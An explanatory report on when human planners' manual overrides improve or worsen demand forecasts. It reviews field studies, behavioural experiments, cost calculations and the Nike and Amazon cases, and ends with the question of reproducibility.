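In every study so far where the forecasting method is known, planners were correcting fairly simple statistical forecasts. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million machine-learning forecasts at a large European retailer, each for the sales of one product in one shop on one day in 2019. On average, the planners' overrides did not make the forecasts more accurate.

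The average again combines two opposite effects. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large cuts were generally more accurate but rarer. The difference between upward and downward overrides therefore remained even with a better algorithm. The 30 million forecasts include those that planners left alone, so this result is based on a smaller number of overrides.

*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment in retail in which the value of human intervention depended on the kind of forecast. People added the most value to machine-learning forecasts at long horizons with low uncertainty, and the least at short horizons with high uncertainty. Forecasts of daily sales for one product in one shop have a very short horizon, and those sales are often erratic, so it is not surprising that the planners in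 the European study added no value on average.

This finding also limits how far a company can rely on the older studies. The four-company study, its later reanalysis and the promotional study all measured forecasts one period ahead. If planners are more useful when forecasting further ahead, these studies understate their value to a company that orders stock months in advance.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

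The table brings together the studies that report results by direction.

| Study and setting | Upward overrides | Downward overrides | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fildes and colleagues, three manufacturers | MAPE worse, MdAPE better | Better | MAPE 3.6 points better |
| Fildes and colleagues, retailer | Much worse | Better | MAPE about 13 points worse |
| Davydenko and Fildes, one manufacturer | Error 4% lower | Error 29% lower | Error 10% lower |
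| Trapero and colleagues, one manufacturer | MAPE worse, MdAPE slightly better | Better | MAPE worse, MdAPE slightly better |
| Khosrowabadi and colleagues, European retailer | Large ones often inaccurate | Large ones generally more accurate | No gain |

Downward overrides did better than upward ones in every case. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because some of the same researchers produced four of the five results, and the reanalysis in the third row uses some of the same data as the first. But the European retailer result comes from a different team and country, and involves a different forecasting method.

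Part of the advantage may also come from which forecasts planners chose to lower. At the manufacturers, these started with a much higher MAPE than the ones planners raised, so there was more error to remove. But the two groups started with almost equal median errors, and the downward overrides still reduced the median more.

Studies agree much less on whether overrides help overall. The newest large analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, found a benefit for only just over half of SKUs. It applied one method to public data from six studies to remove differences in calculation, but the results still varied between datasets. The conflicts between earlier studies therefore do not come only from their choice of error measure. Because the analysis reuses existing data, it offers a fairer comparison but adds no new companies.

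The studies also conflict on whether planners are more useful when sales are steady or erratic. In the four-company study, overrides helped more for SKUs with steadier sales, which fits the results of Revilla and colleagues. But according to Feddersen, a 1992 study by Sanders and Ritzman found that experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method when sales were stable and better when sales were highly variable. Those planners made their own forecasts, though, and people may use their knowledge differently when they start from a system forecast.

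A company should be careful about using such results to compare its own planners. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, warns that some reviewers may receive harder cases than others, and that a link between overrides and errors does not prove that the reviewer caused the change in accuracy. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. The pharmaceutical company in the four-company study may have had better planners than the retailer, or products that were easier to forecast.

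Most of these results provide little evidence about slow sellers. The four-company study left out cases with sales or system forecasts below 10 units, and Trapero and colleagues removed 28% of their records for containing a zero. *The effects of integrating management judgement into intermittent demand forecasts* (Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2009) examined such products separately and measured how overrides affected both stock control and accuracy. The effect on stock is the more useful test for a spare part that sells twice a year, because a forecast of zero would be right in most months but would leave a company that relied on it without the part whenever a customer needed one.

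## Why planners override, and when they know something the model does not

The best reason to override a forecast is to add a fact that the software does not have. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954, and Feddersen retells it. A statistical model predicts, usually well, who will go to the cinema. But anyone who learns that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model and predict that the person will stay at home. Researchers call such a fact a broken-leg cue.

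The model's good record is irrelevant to that case because its data contain hardly any broken legs. The broken leg is also certain, and its effect is obvious. A confirmed order from a new customer or a fire at a component's only supplier comes close to this standard, but much of what planners hear does not. For example, a salesperson's impression that a customer sounds keener than usual is also missing from the model, but it may have no connection with next month's sales.

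In a 1988 study, Edmundson and colleagues compared practitioners who knew both the products and the industry with others who knew only the industry. According to Feddersen, they found that only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate. Product knowledge may also explain why Sanders and Ritzman's warehouse planners had an advantage only when sales were highly variable. Such variation may have causes that a planner knows about, such as one large customer who orders twice a year. Product knowledge cannot help if the variation is random, which may be why studies disagree on whether planners are more useful when sales are erratic.

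In 1990, Blattberg and Hoch estimated how much managers' knowledge adds to statistical forecasts at five companies. The managers' forecasts were about as accurate as the models' but explained, on average, 25% of the variation that the models had left unexplained.

### Counting the same fact twice

A broken-leg cue is useful only if the model does not already include it. The obvious mistake is to adjust by hand for a promotion that an analyst has already coded. A less obvious one can follow any lasting change in demand. Once the change affects sales, it soon affects the system forecast too, so a planner who keeps adjusting for it can count it twice.

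Suppose a new customer starts buying 100 units a month, and the software uses simple exponential smoothing with an α of 0.2. Before the customer's first purchase, the planner should add 100 units to the forecast. After m months of higher sales, the system forecast has already risen by

100 × (1 − 0.8ᵐ)

units, which is 36 after two months and 59 after four. The right override is therefore 64 units after two months and 41 after four. A planner who is still adding 100 units after four months will forecast 59 units too high, and would do better not to override at all.

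Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse a general form of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, a person has private information, receives an AI system's recommendation and may combine the two badly. One such mistake, which they call correlation neglect, is treating overlapping evidence as independent. If the planner and the software both expect higher sales because of the same strong month, their agreement is not a reason to forecast even higher.

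People also tend to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they know anything useful themselves. Suppose a planner always averages the system forecast with their own. The system forecast for one SKU is 600 units, and the planner knows of an extra order for 200, so the final forecast is 700 when it should be 800. For another SKU with a system forecast of 600, the planner has no extra information but guesses 660, so the final forecast is 630 when it should have stayed at 600. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested for this habit by showing people online an algorithm's predictions and asking them to predict demand for 20 products. They found that the habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

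### Seeing patterns in noise

Planners often override a forecast because recent sales seem to show something the software has missed. In 1993, O'Connor and colleagues tested whether people adapt to change better than a formula does. MBA and PhD students forecast artificial series whose level changed, so the researchers knew which movements were real and which were random. According to Feddersen, the students responded to the real changes more slowly than exponential smoothing did and extrapolated from random movements.

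Planners can easily find a story for a random movement. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a forecaster who explains a jump in sales by saying that customers were stocking up before a price increase. Customers had not done this before the previous year's increase, which the forecaster puts down to high interest rates and a lot of uncertainty. An explanation that can fit either outcome does not help to predict the next one. Fildes and Goodwin also suggest that because making overrides feels like a skill, planners can come to believe that they can predict random movements.

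### Overweighting recent sales

How strongly a forecast should respond to the latest sales depends on the product. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) studied whether people adjust their response accordingly. Participants forecast series containing two kinds of random shock, according to the replication report by Katok, Kyle Hyndman and colleagues (2023). A temporary shock affects one period, like a week of unusual weather, while a permanent shock changes the level of demand from then on. Temporary shocks came in two sizes, 10 and 40, and permanent shocks in three, 0, 10 and 40.

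If these sizes are standard deviations and the shocks follow a normal distribution, exponential smoothing gives the best possible forecast once the series has run for a while. With n for the size of the temporary shocks and c for the size of the permanent ones, the best α is

α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4n² / c²))

| Temporary shocks | Permanent shocks | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 40 | 0 | 0 (use the long-run average) |
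| 40 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.94 |

Kremer and colleagues found that people overreacted to forecast errors when demand was relatively stable and underreacted when it was unstable. Someone who behaved as if α were 0.5 for every series would make both mistakes. Massey and Wu had earlier proposed an explanation in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). They called it system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal and only secondarily to the kind of system that produced it.

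The bias reduced accuracy more in the stable series. A planner with no outside information about a steady product should therefore be especially reluctant to change its forecast after one surprising month. At the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, people in review meetings examined the latest movements closely and often ignored older data. Some forecasters even fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of sales, which made the system forecasts more sensitive to recent sales before anyone had overridden them.

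### Promotions and rumours

Fildes and Goodwin think optimism is the main reason why upward overrides do worse than downward ones, especially when sales and marketing staff are enthusiastic about a promotion. This is plausible, but company records cannot show what a planner believed.

Another possible cause, suggested by experiments, is that people do not make more cautious predictions when their evidence is weak. Feddersen cites a 1973 study in which Kahneman and Tversky gave students information of varying predictive value. Students with less useful information should have stayed closer to the average, but their predictions were just as extreme. A planner who does the same will add as much to the forecast for an untested promotion as for one the company has run ten times.

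Some apparent optimism may also come from confusion about the task, which warning planners against optimism would not correct. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov found that forecasters tend to overestimate sales because they fail to separate a sales forecast from a demand plan, according to the summary by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*.

Rumours are even weaker evidence. In a 2011 experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, participants received rumours that gave the direction in which a forecast should move but not the amount, and that were right only 62.5% of the time. According to Feddersen, participants were particularly persistent in acting on them. Suppose sales rise by 100 units if such a rumour is true and fall by 100 if it is false. The expected change is 0.625 × 100 − 0.375 × 100, or 25 units, so a planner who adds the full 100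 will forecast 75 units too high on average.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Remus and colleagues gave business students correct rumours, incorrect rumours or none. They reported in 1998 that the students used the correct rumours successfully and quickly identified the incorrect ones. In a company, though, a planner may find it hard to ignore a rumour from a senior manager, even after learning that it is unreliable.

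### Do people stop when overrides cost them money?

Planners may not drop bad habits even after seeing the results. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people could revise their own forecasts after seeing a statistical one. They kept giving their own forecasts too much weight, even when feedback showed that this was costing them money. In a 1996 experiment, the same researchers asked participants to forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach and gave some of them temperature data. Participants could tell whether the temperatures were a good or a poor guide to sales, but they did not learn to give the data more weight over time.

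Feddersen objects that the 1995 experiment used "winner takes all" incentives, which reward extreme forecasts. Someone who copies the statistical forecast will rarely win, so departing from it can be sensible even if it increases the average error. Most planners do not compete this way, so the result may exaggerate how stubborn they are.

Planners may also get less useful feedback than participants in an experiment. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that feedback helps less when interventions are rare, because there are too few results to judge them by. A planner who overrides an SKU's forecast twice a year would need many years to learn from that SKU alone.

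### Distrust of algorithms

Planners may also override a good forecast because they have seen the software make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how such experience affects people's choices. In three, participants used application data to predict how well business students had performed. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Four of the studies varied whether participants first saw the results of a statistical model, a human forecaster, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus.

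The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The 741 participants who saw both the model's results and the human results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

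Participants lost confidence in the model more easily than in people. In the first study, those who had seen neither the model's results nor their own rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a person. This seems to contradict the 2015 studies, but participants in those studies also tended to choose the model if they knew nothing about its performance. They turned against it after seeing its errors. A planner sees the software's errors every month, and probably remembers the occasional very large one most easily.

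Planners may also override forecasts because they are overconfident rather than because they distrust the software. In an experiment on fact-checking with AI predictions, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave the predictions too little weight mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, not because they underestimated the AI. Dietvorst and colleagues found instead that lower confidence in the model explained participants' choices, while confidence in the human forecaster did not. The tasks were very different, so both results may be right. A company that wants fewer overrides may therefore need to show planners their own track record as well as the software's.

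### A small amount of control

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast school students' percentile scores on a maths test. They told participants that a model they could use was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% if they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% if they could change half of the forecasts by any amount.

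The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second study with over 800 people, 47% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it. Among those who could change each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. On average, they used only about half to two-thirds of the allowed change. People seem to have wanted only some control. Those who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them started from the model.

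Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test on a task closer to demand forecasting. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Of those who could change the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% of those who could not change them. Explaining how the model worked did not significantly affect this choice.

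Participants who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely were off by 100 bicycles on average. Those who had to accept or reject the model outright were off by 128, and the model itself was off by about 80. Allowing overrides therefore improved accuracy only because many people would otherwise not have used the model at all. A company that can require its planners to start from the system forecast has less to gain from allowing overrides.

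These participants also had the same information as the model, so none of them could know about a broken leg. The experiments show how people treat a model when they have nothing to add to it. A planner with a confirmed order has a better reason to change the forecast.

### Motives other than accuracy

Planners make some overrides for reasons other than improving the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin saw many tiny changes and compared them to a calling card, left to show that the forecaster was still doing the job. A consultant told them that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early on, then accept the rest once they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. If this is common, the order of the agenda partly determines which SKUs get an override.

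Colleagues may encourage planners to override forecasts. In an experiment that Önkal and colleagues published in 2008, people preferred manually adjusted forecasts over purely statistical ones, especially when a human explanation came with them. At the pharmaceutical company that Fildes and Goodwin described in 2021, managers adjusted forecasts partly to satisfy colleagues who wanted the model to fit past sales more closely than it should.

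Departments also want different things from the same number. Feddersen lists several practices that earlier studies of companies had identified:

| Practice | What people do | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | Managers keep the forecast in line with a sales or financial target | Too high when sales fall short of the target |
| Sandbagging | Sales staff forecast low so that they can beat the figure | Too low |
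| Hedging | Sales staff forecast high to make sure they get enough stock | Too high |
| Filtering | Planners cut the forecast to what the factory can supply | Too low when supply is short |
| Second-guessing | A reviewer changes the figure to offset a suspected bias | Either |

These practices can reinforce each other. Suppose sales staff expect to sell 600 units but submit 540, and a planner who knows their habits adds 60. The final forecast is right until the sales staff notice the adjustment and submit 480 the next month. Better forecasting skills would not help, because the sales staff already had an accurate forecast.

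Feddersen argues that overrides like these may be irrational only when judged by accuracy. A salesperson whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has good reason to submit a low one. Overriding forecasts may also help planners keep the skills they would need if the software failed, and people more readily accept a forecast they helped make. The retailer in the four-company study raised its forecasts to avoid running out of stock, which is a legitimate aim.

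This is a good reason not to treat every inaccurate override as a mistake, but it does not justify hiding an override's purpose from the people who use the forecast. An override that earns a salesperson a bonus may cost the company more than the bonus is worth. Planners who change forecasts mainly to stay in practice could do so on a copy that nobody uses to place orders.

### Overriding an AI system

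Most of these experiments used simple statistical models. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, studied people working with a large language model, an AI system that can also use written context such as a product description. The 69 participants in their classroom experiment decided how much stock to order rather than what to forecast, but they faced the similar problem of when to override a recommendation. Each participant managed three products, based on real demand data, under three arrangements. The table gives their average profit scores and the scores of the automatic methods.

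| Who decided the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| AI, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| AI, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the AI's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

People who could override the AI earned about 10% more than the person or the AI working alone, whichever did better. This is unusual, since Baek and colleagues cite a review of many experiments in which teams of people and AI often failed to beat the better of the two. Giving the AI general guidance did not have the same benefit.

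The AI's advice could raise the average score even if nobody did better than both they and the AI would have done alone, because weak participants might have copied the AI while strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person managing the same product with and without the AI, so they compared the distributions of scores. For each person without AI advice, they took the higher of that person's score and the AI's. Suppose 80% of these figures are at or below some level, but only 45% of the people with AI advice score that low. Then at least 35% of people must have done better with the advice than both they and the AI would have done alone. The actual minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. The average gain per person over the same benchmark was clearly positive for only one of the three products.

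Participants departed most from the AI's recommendation after sudden jumps in demand and when they expected a seasonal change, such as weaker sales of blazers in summer. They helped most clearly with a product for which some orders never arrived. The formula still counted the lost orders as stock on the way, so it recommended ordering too little. The AI sometimes failed to detect this and followed the formula, while participants ordered more.

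A lost delivery is close to a true broken-leg cue, because once someone notices it, there is little doubt about what to do. Stronger AI models have come out since the experiment and may miss fewer lost deliveries. But the participants had only the information on the screen, whereas a planner in a company can also phone the supplier.

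## What manual intervention costs in time and money

Phoning a supplier may take a planner only ten minutes, but the company pays for those minutes whether or not the forecast improves. Less visibly, manual intervention also delays the forecast and makes the company dependent on a few people, and a bad override can leave the company with surplus stock or lost sales.

### Planners' time

The pharmaceutical company in the four-company study held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours in total, according to Fildes and Goodwin. That is about half of a full-time job, not counting preparation. If the meetings covered only the 213 SKUs in the study's records, each SKU took about 23 minutes of staff time a month.

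The retailer's four forecasters had far less time. With more than 26,000 forecasts a week between them, each had about 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week. They changed only about 8% of the forecasts, so they could have spent up to four and a half minutes on each change if they had done no other work.

These figures are almost 20 years old. In a 2025 farewell column for *Foresight*, a journal for forecasting practitioners, Paul Goodwin wrote that companies still override forecasts too often and waste time doing so, but he did not estimate the hours. A company can estimate its own hours from the length of its meetings and the number of people who attend.

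Making fewer small changes to forecasts is the easiest way to save time. Raising a forecast by 1% can take as much meeting time as raising it by 30%, and Fildes and Goodwin found that small changes made little difference to accuracy.

The value of an hour's review also depends on the decision the forecast informs. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019) argues that people have less time to adjust frequent, short-term forecasts and gain less from each adjustment. Correcting next week's stock forecast affects one week's orders, while a change to a long-term capacity forecast may alter a large investment.

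### Software, training and delay

Gibson reports on a late 2025 Gartner survey of organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these, 83% had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning, including 51% that had spent between $3 million and $10 million. These sums include AI and cover every kind of planning, so they are a poor guide to the price of a forecasting package.

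The cost of manual intervention includes only the extra spending it requires, such as additional user licences and training for reviewers. Most of the licence fee does not count, because the company needs the software to calculate the system forecast even if nobody changes it.

Delay is easier to overlook. Suppose a supplier takes four weeks to deliver, and the review adds a week between the latest sales figures and the order. The forecast then has to cover five weeks instead of four. If the errors in different weeks are independent and similar in size, the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of weeks, so the company needs

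√(5 / 4) − 1 = 12%

more safety stock for the same level of service. For a company with $1 million of safety stock, that is about $118,000 of extra stock. If holding stock costs 25% of its value a year, the delay costs about $30,000 a year.

The retailer also depended heavily on its four forecasters. If one had left, the other three would each have had almost 8,700 forecasts a week until the company hired and trained a replacement.

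### When an override pays for itself

Overrides are worth their cost if

units of error removed × cost per unit of error > hours × hourly wage + other costs

At $50 an hour, the pharmaceutical company's 80 hours would cost $4,000 a month. If each unit of error costs $2, the overrides have to remove 2,000 units of error a month to break even. The week's delay in the example above would add about $2,500 a month and raise the break-even point to roughly 3,200 units.

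The $2 cost per unit of error is an assumption, but a company can estimate its own figure. Suppose a product costs $48 and holding it costs 25% of that a year, or $1 a month. Suppose also that 90% of the units of error only leave surplus stock for a month, while the other 10% each lose a sale with a margin of $11. The average cost per unit of error is then 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2.

The same rule applies to a single override. Five minutes at $50 an hour costs $4.17, so if each unit of error costs $2, the override has to reduce the error by just over 2 units to break even. That is 0.2% of sales for an SKU that sells 1,000 units a month, but 21% for one that sells 10. Reviewing slow sellers therefore rarely pays, unless each unit is valuable or running out is very expensive.

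In the earlier four-month example, the planner removed 20 units of error. At $2 a unit, that is worth $40 a month, enough to pay for 48 minutes of work on that SKU. The managers added back 10 units, which cost the company $20 a month on top of their time.

To measure the benefit of manual review, a company has to count the net change in error across all the forecasts its planners reviewed, including those they made worse and those they discussed but left unchanged. Cutting review hours is a real saving only if the company can give the planners other useful work or employ fewer of them.

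### What judgement does to stock

The cost per unit of error is the hardest part of this calculation, because a surplus and a shortage of the same size rarely cost the same. Some researchers have therefore measured the effect of overrides on stock directly. The study of slow sellers by Syntetos and colleagues did this at a pharmaceutical company, and *Judging the judges* (Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan, 2010) did it for fast-moving pharmaceutical products. The effects on stock were of a different order of magnitude from the changes in accuracy, so accuracy alone could not explain them.

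A later study, *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels* (Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim, 2016), gives the effect in euros, although for stock targets rather than forecasts. It examined spare parts at the European logistics operation of an electronics manufacturer, where software calculated an order-up-to level for each part, the level to which each order should restore the stock. Four logistics staff could change these levels, and they made 4,419 changes between April 2009 and May 2011.

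The researchers simulated outcomes with and without the changes for 179 parts in class A, the company's most important class, and 228 in class B. They also simulated a simple formula that staff could consult, which multiplies average weekly demand over the past 24 weeks by 19 for A parts and 23 for B parts. The fill rate is the share of demand that the company can meet from stock.

| Stock target | A parts: stock | A parts: fill rate | B parts: stock | B parts: fill rate |
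|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's target | €1,075,021 | 99.3% | €131,876 | 96.2% |
| After staff changes | €1,068,503 | 99.3% | €133,133 | 96.5% |
| Simple formula | €1,036,226 | 99.3% | €135,394 | 96.8% |

For A parts, the changes reduced stock by about €6,500 without affecting service. At a holding cost of 25%, that saves about €1,600 a year, which would pay for 33 hours of work at €50 an hour. The simple formula reduced stock by almost €39,000, about six times as much, with the same fill rate and without anyone having to review each part.

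The result depends partly on how the simulation calculates orders. With a different ordering rule, the staff reduced the stock of A parts by 3.2%, but the fill rate fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. Syntetos and colleagues had no data on the cost of running out, so they could not tell whether the reduction in stock was worth the lower fill rate.

### Field experiments on profit

Two field experiments in car parts retail measured profit and reached opposite conclusions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from certain stores. Its merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could overrule the software. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchants in the others.

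The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. This difference between products is the more reliable finding, because the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level in several of the researchers' checks.

Merchants did better in a newer experiment. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that letting merchants change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average, compared with automation alone.

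The difference may come from what the merchants controlled. In 2020 they overruled the software's final decision, while in the newer experiment they changed the forecast and the algorithm still turned it into a stocking decision. A merchant who knew that demand would rise could raise the forecast without having to work out how much stock to hold. The newer experiment is closer to an ordinary forecast override, so it is more relevant to a company deciding whether to allow overrides.

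Most of the gain came from a small share of the products. The 24 merchants managed 17,476 SKUs. Kesavan and colleagues divide these into tenths in their web appendix by gross margin, which is the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the margin per unit.

| SKUs by gross margin | Share of all gross margin | Effect of merchants' changes on profit | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 62% | Gain | 66% |
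| Second tenth | 21% | Gain | 31% |
| Third tenth | 8% | Gain | 10% |
| Fourth to sixth | 6% | No clear effect | 2% |
| Seventh to ninth | 3% | Loss | −10% |
| Lowest tenth | 0.2% | No clear effect | 1% |

If the merchants had changed forecasts only for the top three tenths, the gain would have been about 7% larger, and they would have reviewed less than a third of the SKUs. This slightly overstates what a company could achieve, because it depends on choosing the best groups after seeing the results. But a company can rank its SKUs by last year's gross margin before the review starts. Among established products, the merchants changed forecasts for nearly the same share of high-margin SKUs (82%) as low-margin ones (79%).

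The experiment also shows that profit can rise even when average accuracy barely changes. Across established products, the merchants' changes left the average squared error almost the same, because they reduced it for high-margin products but seem to have increased it for low-margin ones. Profit rose on the high-margin products and showed no clear change on the others. A company that looked only at average accuracy would have concluded that the changes weren't worth the merchants' time.

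Kesavan and colleagues also explain why planners with useful information can still make forecasts worse. If each error is the forecast minus actual demand, then

variance of final error = variance of system error + variance of change + 2 × covariance of system error and change

Every change adds some variance. The total falls only if the merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the covariance negative, and if this effect outweighs the added variance. In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the total variance fell by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770.

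To apply the break-even rule, a company has to compare the extra profit with the merchants' pay. If 24 merchants who cost $100,000 a year each spent a tenth of their time changing forecasts, the work would cost $240,000 a year. A 4.92% gain in profit would cover this if the products made at least $4.9 million a year in profit without the changes.

### Nike and the cost of an untested system

Too little human checking of forecasts can cost far more than review meetings do. In 2001, after relying on demand-planning software from i2, Nike had too many Air Garnett shoes and too few Air Jordans, according to CIO Australia's *Nike Rebounds*. Nike lost around $100 million in sales. Its profit for the quarter was $97 million, at least $48 million below forecast, *Baseline* magazine reported.

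At $50 an hour, that $48 million would pay for 80 hours of review a month for 1,000 years. The comparison is fair only if a review would have caught the problem. This is far from certain, because Nike had about 200 planners who used its demand and supply planning systems and could have intervened.

Nike blamed the software, and i2 blamed Nike's customised implementation. Nike's chief information officer, Gordon Steele, later told CIO Australia that the company could probably have taken more time over the rollout, and that the software's quality and the planners' preparation could have been better. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*, the computer maker Dell was happily using i2's software at the time, which makes it less likely that the software alone was to blame.

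Nike's solution was to change systems rather than have planners override more forecasts. In spring 2001 it moved short- and medium-range planning for sneakers to its SAP system, which relied more on orders and invoices than on predictive algorithms, CIO Australia reports. Nike asks retailers to commit to orders far in advance, so it had better information about future demand than past sales could provide. The case therefore supports testing a new system and using confirmed orders more than it supports routine overrides.

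### Amazon and the removal of overrides

Under a programme called "hands off the wheel", Amazon shifted demand forecasting, stock ordering and price negotiation from staff to algorithms, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Staff could override the software at first, but Amazon discouraged this as the software proved effective, according to the payments and commerce news site PYMNTS. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, recalled that Amazon realised "a lot of expensive employees" were spending their time on work it should automate.

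ChannelX's *How Amazon works* (2018) reports that Amazon staff became reluctant to overrule the forecast even when a supplier told them about a coming marketing campaign. Ignoring such news may cost Amazon some sales, but checking every product would cost it far more than it would cost a small manufacturer. Mital's *Anomaly Detection in Automated Buying Systems* describes systems that order hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of stock a year across millions of products. Reviewing each of a million products for one minute a month would take about 100 full-time employees.

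Amazon still needed people to find out why forecasts went wrong. Its software, for example, had trouble forecasting sales of white socks. People reviewing the data found 58,000 colour categories, many created by misspellings, and standardising the colours solved the problem, according to TheWrap. Cleaning the data also improved later forecasts, whereas an override would have corrected the forecast for only one product in one period.

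Amazon says it aimed to move employees to new work rather than cut jobs. If so, part of the benefit came from the work they did next, and counting only saved wages would leave that out.

Amazon's experience shows that a very large retailer can run this way, but it does not measure the effect on profit. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites better evidence, a controlled field experiment in which an algorithm had fewer stock-outs and held less stock than human buyers.

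### What automatic forecasting costs

Automatic forecasting has its own costs. In the same issue of *Foresight* as Goodwin's column, Fotios Petropoulos and Evangelos Spiliotis list data collection and the salaries of the analysts, data scientists and engineers who build and maintain the models. They also list computing time, which companies often overlook. A retailer such as Walmart or Tesco may sell 50,000 to 200,000 SKUs in 5,000 to 10,000 stores, and needs a forecast for each SKU in each store.

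Petropoulos and Spiliotis describe several ways to reduce the computing time with little or no loss of accuracy:

- **Trying fewer models.** In tests on 50,000 monthly series, choosing from 8 exponential smoothing models instead of 30 reduced computing time by 70% and improved accuracy by 10% as measured by the MASE.
- **Estimating parameters less precisely.** For simple exponential smoothing, trying only six values of α (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) took about 90% less time than a full search and was about as accurate. This test used just over 300 series with no trend or seasonal pattern.
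- **Choosing a new model less often.** For most of the monthly series in another test, it was best to repeat the model selection every four to eight months and only update the existing model in between.

By one rough estimate, the smaller set of models could save large online retailers about $1,000,000 a year in computing costs if they forecast daily. At $50 an hour, the same sum would pay for 20,000 hours of planners' time, or about ten full-time employees for a year. For a company that forecasts a few thousand SKUs each month, the computing cost of ordinary statistical methods is probably trivial next to the cost of even one planner.

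More complex methods can cost more without being worth it. Goodwin cites the forecaster Stephan Kolassa's view that simple methods may give satisfactory results at a fraction of the cost of AI.

Most companies in 2026 are still far from automating their planning to the extent that Amazon has automated its retail buying. Gartner predicts that by 2030 few companies will make even a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. The prediction covers more than forecasting, but it suggests that most companies will keep paying for human review. According to Gibson, Gartner sees the most potential for automation in routine decisions such as replenishing stock, and expects decisions about inventory policy and supply network design to keep requiring human judgement.

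AI now receives 67% of digital investment in supply chains, but 55% of chief supply chain officers are unclear about the return, according to another Gartner survey reported in *Chief supply chain officers unclear on AI investment returns* (Davison, 2026).

The break-even rule applies to this spending too. A $3 million investment spread over five years costs $600,000 a year, which would pay for 12,000 hours of planners' time at $50 an hour. A company whose reviews take 80 hours a month would save only 960 hours a year by ending them, so it would have to recover most of the investment through better forecasts or lower stock.

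## Why a forecast that depends on judgement is hard to reproduce

A company that spends 80 hours a month reviewing forecasts may still be unable to explain, a year later, how it arrived at a particular number. If so, it cannot tell whether a planner's accurate forecast came from good information or luck, and a new planner cannot carry on the work in the same way.

### Three tests

Suppose the records show a final forecast of 650 units for an SKU. The company can test three things:

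- **Repeatability:** whether the same planner, given the same data, would arrive at 650 again.
- **Reproducibility:** whether a colleague could get to 650 from the planner's data, settings and notes.
- **Replicability:** whether a finding based on such forecasts, for example that this planner's overrides reduce the error, also holds for other products or next year's sales.

In *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research*, Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues (2015) define the last two terms this way, although some researchers swap them. Boylan and colleagues also distinguish exact from approximate reproducibility. A result is approximately reproducible to 1% if other people's results differ from it by no more than 1%. That is close enough for most companies, since ordering 652 units instead of 650 rarely matters.

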